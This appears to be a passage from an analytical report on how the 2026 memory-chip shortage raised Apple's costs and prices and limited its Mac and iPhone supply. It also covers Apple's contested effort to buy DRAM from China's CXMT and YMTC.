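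The most likely explanation is timing. A fourfold rise is close to what had already happened, since DRAM cost about four and a half times as much as a year earlier and was on course for about five times by the end of 2026. If prices then kept rising by 10% to 15% a quarter, they would reach 7.4 times the starting level in the second half of 2027. So 45% makes sense as a forecast for late 2027 if price rises don't slow, or for an earlier date if the phone also gets more memory.

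An extra $255 of memory per iPhone does not fit what Apple was paying in 2026. Apple doesn't publish unit sales, but TechInsights estimated that it shipped 61.5 million iPhones in the March quarter. At $255 each, the extra memory would have cost $15.7 billion, or about 14% of Apple's revenue for the quarter. With nothing to offset it, that would have cut the gross margin from 49% to about 35%.

The drop from March to the midpoint of the December forecast is only 3.8 points. If costs rose by $255 a phone, Apple would need to recover about $185 on each iPhone through higher prices and savings on other parts to reach that midpoint.

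A fourfold rise fits the accounts better. It would add $120 to the cost of each phone, or $7.4 billion in total, which is 6.6 points of margin. Price increases and savings of about $50 a phone would reduce the drop to 3.8 points. This is a rough test because it uses March sales volumes, leaves out Macs and iPads, and attributes the whole fall in margin to memory. Apple was also still using chips it had bought earlier, so its recorded costs were lower than what it was paying for new ones.

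## How much of the cost has Apple passed on to buyers?

Apple has passed on much of the extra cost of memory, and probably a larger share of it on Macs and iPads than on iPhones. On June 25, 2026, it raised US starting prices by 14% to 33% for Macs and by 20% to 29% for iPads. In September, it priced the iPhone 18 Pro $100, or 9%, above its predecessor. That increase probably covered 60% to 75% of the added cost of making the phone.

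### The June price rises

Tim Cook, then chief executive, warned buyers about a week ahead in an interview with Rolfe Winkler of the Wall Street Journal. Daring Fireball's *Tim Cook, in Interview With WSJ* (2026) quotes him as calling price increases "unavoidable" and the situation "unsustainable". He would not say when prices would rise, by how much or on which products. Cook said he had seen nothing like it in more than 40 years, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Says Apple Facing Unprecedented Problem* (2026).

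The blogger John Gruber, quoted in *Apple Hardware Price Hikes* (Tsai, 2026), could not remember Apple ever giving such a warning before. He explained that Apple treats price as part of a product's brand and does not normally change it when the cost of parts rises or falls.

Apple blamed its price increases on demand from AI data centres and said it had never seen the price of a component rise so far so fast. It also said it needed to "begin" raising prices, which MacRumors took as a hint of more increases to come. The old and new prices below are from MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (2026).

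| Product (cheapest version) | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iMac | $1,299 | $1,499 | 15% |
| Mac mini (M4) | $599 | $799 | 33% |
| Mac mini (M4 Pro) | $1,399 | $1,599 | 14% |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |
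| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% |
| iPad mini | $499 | $599 | 20% |
| iPad Air | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| HomePod mini | $99 | $129 | 30% |
| HomePod | $299 | $349 | 17% |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi) | $129 | $199 | 54% |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi and Ethernet) | $149 | $249 | 67% |
| Vision Pro | $3,499 | $3,699 | 6% |

In Fortune's technology newsletter, Nusca (2026) gave narrower ranges for the price increases, 15% to 20% for Macs and 15% to 25% for iPads. The basic iPad and the Mac Studio both went up by more than that.

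Apple had stopped selling the $599 M4 Mac mini, which has 256 gigabytes of storage, but brought it back in June at $799. That was the old price of the next version up, so $799 bought less storage than before.

Prices often rose more for versions with more memory or storage, as one would expect if memory was the cause. EveryMac's *June 2026 Apple Price Hikes* (2026) lists every configuration. The 11-inch iPad Air went up by $150 in the three smaller storage sizes and by $250 in the largest. The Mac Studio with the faster version of the M4 Max chip went up by $1,000. The HomePod fits this explanation less well, because its price rose by $50 even though a speaker needs very little memory.

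Apple raised the price of the MacBook Neo by $100 and the MacBook Air by $200. At the industry's average DRAM price, about $15 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2026, the Neo's 8 gigabytes cost about $95 more than a year earlier, and the Air's 16 gigabytes about $190 more. These estimates are rough because Apple does not pay the industry average, and they leave out NAND flash. Still, the increases look about large enough to recover the added cost in dollars, but not to maintain Apple's percentage margin.

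The June increase was the MacBook Air's second of the year. Apple had already added $100 in March, when it introduced the M5 model, according to Oninvest's *Apple revealed the new MacBooks and increased their starting price*. The March increase also came with double the base storage, 512 gigabytes, while the June increase came with nothing extra. The cheapest MacBook Air went from $999 to $1,299 in under four months.

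### Were the increases unavoidable?

Critics pointed out that Apple was making record profits and had plenty of cash, as Fortune noted in July. The writer Adam Engst, also quoted by Tsai, agreed that Apple could have absorbed the cost by accepting much lower margins, but said it is in business to maximise profit. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, had expected Apple to keep prices roughly stable and make up the difference with profit from services, which have a gross margin of 76.7%. The price increases were therefore "unavoidable", as Cook put it, only if Apple had to keep its margin near its usual level.

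Engst also relayed Winkler's explanation of how Apple had avoided raising prices until June. Apple has long charged much more for extra memory and storage than the chips cost, and that profit helped it absorb the rising cost of chips. By June, flash drives sold separately cost nearly as much as Apple's storage upgrades, and sometimes more, so little of that profit was left.

Other companies were also passing on higher costs. Microsoft announced the same day that Xbox consoles would cost $100 to $150 more and that it would stop selling the version with the most storage, Oreskovic reported. Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had raised prices or put less memory in their products. Several analysts said rivals might have to raise prices more sharply than Apple because Apple's close ties with suppliers had spared it the full increase in memory costs, according to a report carried by Euronext. Apple's shares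 fell nearly 5% on the news, and Dell's fell more than 8%.

### Why Macs and iPads went first

Apple did not raise the prices of the iPhone, Apple Watch or AirPods in June, and its statement did not explain why. Nabila Popal, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Oreskovic that Apple might be trying to "mentally prepare" customers. She said an increase of $100 or even $200 on an iPhone would seem relatively small to them after they had seen some Macs go up by $300.

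Oreskovic gave a more commercial reason, which is that professionals may put up with another $300 on an expensive laptop, but Apple has much less room to raise the price of a mass-market product. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research warned that consumer brands can eventually price themselves out of the market, and that nobody knows in advance how large an increase it takes. iPhones bring in about half of Apple's revenue, so a pricing mistake there would cost it far more than one on the iPad.

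Timing probably mattered too. TidBITS's *Apple Raises Prices for Many Products* lists the time until the next model among the factors Apple considers when it sets a price. New iPhones were only 11 weeks away, and a price increase can draw less attention when the product is new. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because in June Apple also raised the prices of the Mac mini and Mac Studio, whose replacements it announced on August 25, two weeks before the new iPhones.

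The iPhone's importance and the timing of its launch together explain the order well enough. Popal's theory may also be right, but a $100 increase in September would have looked the same whether or not Apple was preparing anyone for it.

### What the autumn models cost

By autumn, Apple had replaced many of the products whose prices it had raised in June. It raised prices again for some of the new models and kept the June prices for others.

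| Product (cheapest version) | Before June 25 | After June 25 | New model | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,099 | $1,099 | $1,199 | 9% |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,199 | $1,199 | $1,299 | 8% |
| iPhone Duo | no predecessor | no predecessor | $1,999 | none to measure |
| Mac mini | $599 | $799 | $899 | 50% |
| Mac Studio | $1,999 | $2,499 | $2,499 | 25% |
| iPad mini | $499 | $599 | $699 | 40% |
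| iMac | $1,299 | $1,499 | $1,499 | 15% |
| 14-inch MacBook Pro, standard screen | $1,699 | $1,999 | $1,999 | 18% |
| 14-inch MacBook Pro, touchscreen | $2,199 | $2,499 | $2,899 | 32% |
| 16-inch MacBook Pro, touchscreen | $2,699 | $2,999 | $3,399 | 26% |

For the touchscreen models, the earlier prices are those of the M5 Pro laptops they replaced.

The iPhone 18 Pro gives the fairest comparison. It starts at $1,199 with 256 gigabytes of storage (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299*, 2026). The iPhone 17 Pro started at $1,099 with the same storage (MacRumors, *Apple Announces iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max With New Design*, 2025). The new phone has a faster chip and a variable-aperture main camera, but iPhones improve every year. The $100 increase was smaller than many analysts had suggested over the summer. PhoneArena's *Apple raises prices on a wide range of products*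 had put the likely range at $50 to $300.

The iPhone Duo's price can't be used to measure the effect of memory costs. Its 7.6-inch inner screen folds on a hinge made from more than 100 components, according to Apple. The Duo costs $800 more than the iPhone 18 Pro, but both start with 256 gigabytes of storage, so most of the difference presumably pays for things other than memory.

The touchscreen MacBook Pro is nearly as hard to compare. *Apple's New Touchscreen MacBook Pro Costs Up to $14,549* (Charlton, 2026) reports that the 14-inch model starts at $2,899, up from $2,499, with 24 gigabytes of memory and 1 terabyte of storage. It has the same M5 Pro chip as before, but the screen is now a touch-sensitive OLED panel and the laptop is half a pound lighter. *Apple launches its first touchscreen MacBook Pro, from $2,899* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Cook and Ternus began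 backing the project about four years ago, partly to charge more for premium features. That was well before the shortage, so the $300 Apple added to the old model in June is better evidence of how memory costs affected the price.

The iPad mini's second $100 price increase came with a new OLED screen and a much newer chip (MacRumors, 2026). The Mac mini's chip is two generations newer, but *Apple's New Mac Mini and Mac Studio Are Now Available to Pre-Order* (MacRumors, 2026) attributes the computer's higher price to "reasons that should be familiar by now", presumably memory costs.

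The new iMac is better value than its 15% price increase suggests. Mendes (2026) reported in *New M6 Macs buck Apple’s second wave of price hikes* that Apple kept the price at $1,499 and moved the basic model from 8 processor cores to 10. An iMac with 10 cores also cost $1,499 before June, so buyers who wanted 10 cores could again pay the spring price, though the older machine may have had more ports.

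The 14-inch MacBook Pro with a standard screen also kept its June price. DRAM contract prices continued to rise after June, so Apple was probably absorbing more of the cost on these two Macs in October than in June.

### How much did Apple absorb on the iPhone 18 Pro?

Apple raised the iPhone 18 Pro's starting price by $100. Before the launch, TechInsights estimated that Apple would have to raise it by about $270, to about $1,371, to keep its gross margin, according to Sina Tech's *库克退而不休？* (2026).

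It would be easy to conclude that Apple absorbed $170 on every phone, but that is too much, because keeping the margin percentage takes a price increase larger than the increase in cost:

price increase needed = cost increase ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The cost is $270 multiplied by one minus the margin. The Sina Tech article does not give the margin TechInsights used, and Apple does not publish one for the iPhone. Two of Apple's published margins for the March quarter give a plausible range.

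| Margin assumed | Implied extra cost per phone | Share covered by the $100 | Left for Apple to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.7% (all Apple's devices) | $166 | 60% | $66 |
| 49.3% (the whole company) | $137 | 73% | $37 |

On these assumptions, Apple absorbed about $40 to $65 per phone. If the iPhone's margin is above 49.3%, as it may be, Apple absorbed less. The rest of the $170 is profit Apple gave up rather than a cost it paid, though the margin still falls by seven to nine percentage points.

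Based on the DRAM averages used for the MacBooks, the 12 gigabytes of memory typical of a high-end phone cost about $140 more in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is within the range in the table, although it again leaves out flash storage and does not account for any discount Apple gets.

Apple's actual loss per phone may have been lower at first because of its older stock and savings on other components. The calculation also covers only the cheapest version, and Apple can earn some of the money back from buyers who pay more for extra storage. The iPhone 18 Pro comes with up to 2 terabytes for the first time.

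### Prices since November 2

Ternus told investors on November 2 that Apple had only a few ways to limit the effect of memory costs on consumers (AppleInsider, *Apple's earnings was all about unprecedented memory costs*, 2026). News reports since then show no further price increase on any iPhone, iPad or Mac already on sale. The October models reached stores on November 6 at their announced prices (Levytam, *Touchscreen MacBook Pro, M6 MacBook Pro, iPad mini, and iMac Now Available*, 2026). HomeView, a smart home hub that reached its first buyers in mid-November, costs $299 and has no earlier model to compare it with.

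## Has the shortage limited what Apple can build and ship?

The memory shortage has limited some of what Apple sells. The clearest case is the Mac, where Apple withdrew high-memory versions between March and May 2026. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Apple had cut its shipment plans for the year because it could not get enough DRAM, but Apple has not confirmed this. There is no good evidence that memory caused the long waits for the iPhone Duo or pushed the standard iPhone 18 into 2027.

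### Why a large order no longer secures supply

Apple buys its DRAM mainly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and relies most on Samsung for iPhones. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that Samsung supplied 60% to 70% of the LPDDR5X memory for the iPhone 17 and iPhone 18.

Apple's large orders used to win it discounts because a memory factory costs almost as much to run half full as full. In 2026, a memory maker that lost Apple's order could sell the same capacity to a cloud company, probably for more.

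Sina Tech reported in September that AI companies were paying billions of dollars to reserve memory capacity years ahead, and that data centres had already booked the output of Samsung and SK Hynix. Unlike Apple's big orders for next quarter's phones, these prepayments help memory makers pay for new factories and lower the risk that demand will vanish before the factories open.

Apple's older contracts protected it for a while. In April, analysts believed it had already fixed memory and storage prices for its 2026 iPhones, according to iDrop News' *The Ternus Era*. By September, Sina Tech wrote, long-term agreements had expired and Apple had to renegotiate. Kuo wrote in January that Apple had already moved to negotiating iPhone memory prices every quarter instead of every six months. With shorter terms, a rise in the market price reaches Apple sooner.

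Apple does not appear to have announced a long-term memory contract or a prepayment in 2026, though it could afford one. It held $147 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after spending $25.8 billion on share buybacks that quarter, according to Snell's transcript of the July call. Its largest new supply deal, worth more than $30 billion, is with Broadcom and covers custom chips and wireless parts. Apple may have signed memory deals without announcing them, or it may have held back because a buyer that commits for several years near the top of the market could badly overpay once new factories open.

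By August, memory makers had sold all of their 2027 DRAM and HBM output, according to iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026). Apple may have bought some of it, since "sold out" doesn't mean that it all went to other buyers. Kuo estimated that 15% to 20% of the memory that went to consumer electronics in 2026 would shift to data centres in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Apple may have a plan to 'ease frustration over price hikes'*.

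TrendForce, quoted by Wccftech, thought Apple's large, steady orders and predictable launch schedule helped it get priority from memory makers. That gives Apple an advantage over other phone and laptop makers, but probably not over cloud companies. In *Apple CEO Ternus' design & supply chain pragmatism in AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) described Apple as suffering "payback" from its suppliers, but they have reason to sell to the highest bidder even if they hold no grudge.

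### The Macs Apple stopped selling

Apple began withdrawing Mac configurations in March 2026.

| Date | Option withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Early March | Mac Studio with 512GB of memory |
| Around the end of April | Mac mini with 256GB of storage |
| Early May | Mac Studio with 256GB of memory |
| Early May | Mac mini with 32GB or 64GB of memory |
| By May | Mac Studio with 128GB of memory |

By May, buyers could get no more than 96GB of RAM in a Mac Studio or 48GB in a Mac mini. Apple had dropped the Mac Studio's 512GB option in March, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026) covers most of the later changes, and Tom's Hardware's *Apple quietly axes 128GB Mac Studio amid supply constraints* covers the removal of the 128GB version.

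A shortage of processors doesn't easily explain these withdrawals. The Mac Studio that stayed on sale, with 96GB of memory, uses the same M3 Ultra chip as the withdrawn 256GB and 512GB versions. If that chip had been the only scarce part, Apple would have done better to put each one in the most expensive computer it could sell. Instead it kept the version with the least memory, even though the 512GB option had added $4,000 to the price.

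One Mac Studio with 512GB of memory uses as much DRAM as 64 MacBook Neos or about 43 phones with 12GB each. Dropping that configuration frees memory for many other devices, although the chips are not always interchangeable.

Cost may have mattered as much as quantity. At the industry's average DRAM price in the third quarter, the extra 416GB in the largest Mac Studio memory upgrade would have cost Apple more than $6,000, well over the $4,000 it had charged customers. The price was lower in March, and Apple does not pay the average, but the upgrade was becoming a bad deal for the company. A higher price could have solved that problem, but Apple raised the price of the 256GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000 in March and still withdrew that upgrade two months later. This suggests that Apple was short of chips as well as unhappy with their cost.

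Demand made the shortage worse. Programs that let an AI agent work on a person's own computer, such as OpenClaw, became very popular in early 2026, and they run best on machines with a lot of memory. Tim Cook partly blamed people buying Macs to run these programs for the shortage of desktop Macs, according to Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026). In a normal market, though, Apple could have met this demand by ordering more memory.

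The temporary absence of the 256GB Mac mini is weaker evidence that the shortage limited what Apple could ship. Apple brought the model back in June for $200 more, so the main problem may have been the old price.

Apple may since have restored the largest memory size. Michael Parekh listed a 512GB Mac among the products Apple announced in the last week of October. If the 512GB is memory, Apple found enough chips for at least one very expensive model.

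### Memory or processors?

Apple attributed most of its 2026 shortages to a lack of processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes these processors on its most advanced production lines, called advanced nodes, which AI chips also need. The AI boom has therefore left Apple short of both processors and memory, and a buyer can't tell from a long delivery time alone which one is missing.

In January, Cook told investors that the availability of advanced nodes was constraining Apple's supply, according to Wccftech's *Apple concedes it entered the new year with depleted inventories*. In April he gave the same reason for the iPhone's supply constraints. The iPhone 17's A19 chips are made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is also used for AI chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. He warned that the Mac mini, Mac Studio and MacBook Neo would be in short supply for months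 and again pointed to advanced nodes, according to iClarified's *Apple Warns Mac mini, Mac Studio, and MacBook Neo Shortages Could Last* (2026).

Analyst David Vogt asked Cook in April about securing both processors and memory, including memory from other sources. Cook answered that processors were the main constraint and did not discuss other memory suppliers. Creative Strategies' *Apple Q2 FY2026 Earnings Analysis* suggests that he was protecting Apple's position in negotiations. This is plausible because a buyer gains nothing by telling its suppliers how badly it needs them. Cook's silence on memory is therefore weak evidence that Apple had enough.

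The explanation fits some products better than others. The MacBook Neo has only 8GB of memory, so processors are a likely cause of its shortage. Large Mac Studio configurations need far more memory, and Apple was removing them from sale within days of Cook's answer.

In July, Apple expected supply constraints to increase significantly and to affect the iPhone, Mac and iPad. Cook still attributed them mainly to advanced nodes and to demand that Apple had underestimated, according to iClarified. Michael Parekh noted that Apple's revenue nevertheless grew 12% in the September quarter, above its forecast of 9% to 11%, which had taken those constraints into account. Higher prices contributed to that growth, so it doesn't show that Apple shipped more devices than planned.

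By November, processor supply was improving, but Apple still expected Macs and iPads to be in short supply through the holidays. That makes memory a more likely cause of the shortages than it was in the spring.

Apple also assumes that it could have sold more with more parts. Liu (2026), in *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease*, questioned this after the November results. Sources in Apple's supply chain told Liu that the company was less confident about sales volumes for its 2026 products than it suggested to investors. If they are right, weak demand explains some of the weakness that Apple attributes to supply.

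### Did Apple cut its shipment plans?

In an August 10 report, Kuo said Apple was scaling back its 2026 hardware shipments because of the DRAM shortage, according to MacRumors' *Apple Cutting Back 2026 Hardware Shipments Due to Memory Shortage* (2026). This is the most direct claim that memory reduced Apple's total output.

Kuo made the point while disputing another report, which said TSMC was holding about $1 billion of Apple processors that it couldn't finish until memory arrived. In many Apple devices the memory and processor share a package, so a missing memory chip can hold up the whole part. Kuo agreed that memory was tight, but he said Apple plans processor production at least three months ahead, based on how much memory it expects to have, so TSMC has no reason to build a large surplus.

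This planning method makes it harder to separate the two shortages. Suppose Apple expects enough memory for 50 million phones in the autumn and orders 50 million processors. If buyers then want 55 million phones and some extra memory becomes available, Apple will be short of processors because it ordered too few three months earlier. Cook could therefore be right that processors were the missing part, while Kuo could be right that the memory shortage was the reason.

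That can't account for the whole year. By about October 2025, when the memory shortage was only beginning, Apple would have already ordered the processors it lacked in January. The processor shortage was probably a separate problem at first, and memory may have added to it later.

Kuo's report is somewhat credible because he made it while playing down a story about memory. But he gave no figure for the cut, and the technology site tbreak noted that Apple had not confirmed it.

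Daishin Securities, a South Korean brokerage, gave a very different account from Kuo's. It said Apple was buying up mobile DRAM to keep it from competitors and had raised its iPhone target to 240 million, according to Wccftech's *Daishin Securities*. Both accounts could be true of different months. They could also be true at the same time if Apple was favouring iPhones over Macs and iPads, because Kuo was describing Apple's hardware as a whole.

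In November, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News reported that Apple was aiming to ship about 220 million iPhones in 2027, down from about 233 million. TechSpot's *Apple, Samsung, and Xiaomi are all planning to sell fewer phones* (2026) repeated the figures, which come from unnamed supply-chain sources. Apple's 5.6% cut was the smallest among the companies that lowered their targets. Samsung cut its target by 9.5%, Xiaomi by 25% and Vivo by 29%.

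If the figures are accurate, Apple is doing better than its competitors but is still affected by the shortage. The figures don't prove that Apple can't get the memory for another 13 million phones. More expensive memory makes phones more expensive, so Apple may expect to sell fewer.

### The iPhone Duo

Apple announced the iPhone Duo on September 9, opened pre-orders on October 16 and set October 23 as the first day of sales. People who ordered early could still expect their phones on October 23, while new orders carried a date of January 25 (deCourville, 2026, *Want An iPhone Duo?*). Apple had not postponed the phone, although headlines published within a day of pre-orders opening, such as *iPhone Duo shipping estimates have already been pushed back to 2027* (Chen, 2026), could give that impression.

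Apple blamed demand, which it called "nothing short of extraordinary". A long queue can also mean that a company has made very few phones, and there is good evidence that Apple had trouble making this one. In July, the hinge and the durability of the display were the main bottlenecks, according to MacRumors' *Foldable iPhone Still Faces Production Hurdles, Report Says* (2026). Kuo expected shipments to start in late October or early November because too few displays were passing inspection, according to PhoneArena's *Apple iPhone Ultra faces shipping delays thanks to production issues*. ("iPhone Ultra" was the name the press used before the launch.)

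In late August, factories were reportedly making only a few hundred units a day. tbreak attributed this to strict checks on the hinge and display rather than a straightforward shortage of components. DeCourville hinted that rising component costs might be involved, but offered no evidence.

The January delivery date applied to every storage size from 256GB to 2TB. If NAND flash had been the bottleneck, the 2TB version, which needs eight times as much as the 256GB version, would probably have had a longer wait. DRAM could still have been the bottleneck, because all the versions may contain the same amount of it.

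Apple's interests also make DRAM an unlikely cause. The company decides which of its products get scarce memory, and a phone that starts at $1,999 would be among the last to go without it.

The wait for an iPhone Duo became shorter while memory prices were still rising. *Apple shortens the iPhone Duo wait for some lucky buyers* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple moved up some orders even before the launch. On November 2, Ternus would not say when supply would catch up with demand (AppleInsider, *Apple still can't meet iPhone Duo demand*, 2026). Two weeks later, Apple brought delivery dates for new orders forward by about a month, to before Christmas (AppleInsider, *Order an iPhone Duo now, and you'll probably get it before Christmas*, 2026). The shorter wait is what one would expect if factories were getting better at making a difficult phone.

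### The standard iPhone 18

Apple released the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in autumn 2026 without a standard iPhone 18, which is reportedly due in 2027. The memory shortage looks like an obvious explanation, because holding back the cheaper phone would leave more memory for the Pro models and the Duo in the busiest quarter of the year.

The shortage does not appear to have prompted Apple to split its iPhone launches between autumn and spring. Reports of the plan had circulated since May 2025, several months before the shortage took hold. By April 2026, iDrop News treated an autumn line-up of two Pro phones and a foldable as expected and called it a big change in strategy. Its article was largely about the memory problems awaiting Ternus, but it did not connect them to the new schedule. The shortage may have given Apple another reason to keep to its plan, though no report shows that it did.

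The touchscreen MacBook Pro is a reason to be cautious about blaming product delays on the memory shortage. In May, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought it would more likely launch in early 2027 than in late 2026 because Apple was short of memory, according to MacRumors. Apple put it on sale on November 6.

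## Could Apple buy memory from China?

US law allows Apple to buy standard memory chips from CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, and YMTC, its largest maker of NAND flash. By early December 2026, Apple had not announced a purchase from either company. It had asked the US government to assure it that CXMT would not face tighter rules, and the commerce secretary had said publicly that the administration opposed the plan. Even with approval, Apple might not get many chips, because CXMT was already making as many as it could and selling nearly all of them in China.

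### What CXMT and YMTC could supply

CXMT makes DDR5 memory and LPDDR, the type Apple uses. Corsair, which sells memory modules to people who build their own PCs, uses CXMT's DDR5, according to The Next Web's *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (2026). HP and Acer have put CXMT memory in laptops sold outside the US, according to MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026).

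According to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026), an analyst told CNBC that CXMT was still "two to three generations" behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A maker with older production technology can still build memory to the same industry standard, but it gets fewer bits from each wafer. Its chips may also use more power, which would matter more in a phone than in a desktop computer. The gap is probably widest in HBM, which Apple doesn't use.

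Sumit Sadana, chief business officer of CXMT's rival Micron, said in June that CXMT and YMTC had both steadily improved and gained market share, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Acknowledges China’s Memory Progress While Noting Output Remains Largely Domestic* (2026). In *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, Ang (2026) found experts split on whether CXMT's success would outlast the shortage.

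Apple's designs may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the chips. According to MacRumors, Apple usually has memory configured to suit its own processors, so standard parts could force it to rework some hardware or accept lower performance. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, played this down, telling the Wall Street Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" for memory (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*). Both may be partly right, because the memory follows an industry standard but the package that has to fit Apple's processor may not. Khan also had a reason to stress how standard the parts are, because Apple can order only standard parts freely from CXMT.

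YMTC has come closer than CXMT to supplying Apple. In 2022, Apple finished months of certification work on YMTC's NAND flash, a storage chip with 128 stacked layers of cells. According to *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* (2022), an account of a Nikkei Asia report, Apple planned to use the chips in iPhones sold in China but froze the plan after Washington tightened its export controls. YMTC's chips were therefore good enough for an iPhone four years ago. Apple has held talks with both companies, but the tests reported in 2026 involve only CXMT.

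CXMT has little memory to spare. MacRumors reported that it had reached its production limit for the year by August and was giving priority to Chinese customers such as ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi. China and Hong Kong accounted for 97% of its 2025 revenue, according to The Wire China. HP and Acer had obtained only limited quantities, and CXMT aimed to more than double its capacity by 2028, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026).

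Apple would need roughly 12% of CXMT's output, or about 1% of the world's DRAM, to supply the iPhones it sells in China. This estimate assumes that a fifth of its roughly 233 million iPhones a year go to China, each with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, for a total of about 560 million gigabytes. CXMT took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which at the industry's average price represents about 4.7 billion gigabytes a year. The estimate leaves out Macs and iPads, and CXMT's prices may differ from the average. CXMT looks able to fill an order of that size, but only by taking chips away from its Chinese customers or waiting for new factories.

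### Apple's lobbying and Washington's response

Chinese media reported in February 2026 that Apple was considering CXMT and YMTC as suppliers, according to The Wire China. That month the Pentagon removed both companies from its list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew the change after China hawks in Congress objected, The Next Web reported. A new version of the list in June included both.

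The Financial Times reported in late June that Apple had been lobbying the Commerce Department and other parts of the administration for a guarantee that the department would not put CXMT on the Entity List, which restricts what companies may send to a foreign firm. Six people familiar with the discussions said Apple first approached the department more than a month before the report, so it was looking for Chinese memory well before it raised Mac and iPad prices on June 25.

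On July 1, Bloomberg reported that Apple was negotiating with YMTC as well as CXMT. Tim Cook, then chief executive, had spoken to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026). Apple proposed using the Chinese chips only in devices for the Chinese market, which would free more of its other memory for US devices. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM, according to *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026).

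Representatives John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides objected in a July 14 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to speed up a review of whether to put CXMT on the Entity List. They also wanted tighter restrictions on YMTC and a joint approach with South Korea, Japan and the European Union. They proposed banning American companies from buying Chinese memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure. As worded, that ban would not cover iPhones, but putting CXMT on the Entity List could still have disrupted Apple's plan.

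Micron, the only American company among the three big DRAM makers, lobbied too. It pressed the White House to block the plan and warned that Chinese memory could devastate the US chip industry, according to *Micron fights to kill Apple’s Chinese memory chip plan* (Chawake, 2026). Micron sells memory to Apple and profits from having few competitors. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had been building a relationship with President Trump, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

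In a letter dated July 29, seven U.S. senators asked Apple to commit to keeping CXMT and YMTC memory out of every product, including those it sells abroad, and to answer by August 21. They also asked whether Apple had sought more supply from American or allied makers, and what technical information it had given CXMT during testing. Four of the seven represent New York, Indiana or Idaho, where Micron or SK Hynix is investing in new plants.

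On August 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was testing CXMT chips in iPhones and MacBooks. Its talks with CXMT were at an early stage, and Apple hoped for White House approval before going further. Five days later, Lutnick told the Journal that the administration was "not in favor" of the plan and that there had to be other solutions to the shortage. Asked if he had told Apple so directly, he replied "Plainly," according to Stanciuc. Khan neither confirmed the tests nor ruled out Chinese chips. He said Apple had to consider all options, including pressing its existing suppliers to produce more in the US.

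Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the senators, before or after their deadline, though it may have answered them privately. Ternus told TIME in October that all options had to stay on the table. That is the closest Apple has come to a public response, and he did not commit Apple to anything.

In late August, there were rumours that the administration would change its mind. *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026) described a report that Trump would allow the purchases for devices sold in China after a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. Micron's shares fell on the news, but the report relied heavily on a single social media post. *Apple is only the test* (Han, 2026) also cited sources who thought Washington might relent around the leaders' meeting, expected on September 24. The administration has not publicly approved the purchases.

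CXMT sued the Pentagon in Washington on August 28 to get off its list of military companies, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to link a company to the military. He also said recent rulings on other Chinese companies, including the drone maker DJI, showed that judges were prepared to examine the government's evidence. CXMT argues that its chips are standard civilian parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*.

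The main development since the TIME interview is Senator Tom Cotton's call to ban CXMT from the US market, which was reported on November 12 (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). If the ban covered only the US market, Apple might still be able to use the chips in phones for China. But Cotton's demand shows that opposition in Congress had not faded, and there has been no sign since then that Apple has reached a deal with CXMT or won over the administration.

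### What US law forbids

The US measures against the two companies restrict what American companies may send them and what the government may buy, but none forbids a private company from buying their chips.

| Measure | Companies affected | What it restricts | What it means for Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | CXMT and YMTC | contracts with the Defense Department | Apple may buy their chips |
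| Commerce Department's Entity List | YMTC | sending controlled goods or technical information to the company without a licence | Apple may buy standard chips, but needs a licence to share controlled information |
| Export rules for advanced chip factories in China | CXMT and YMTC | sending controlled goods or technical information to those factories without a licence | the same limits apply to custom chips from CXMT |
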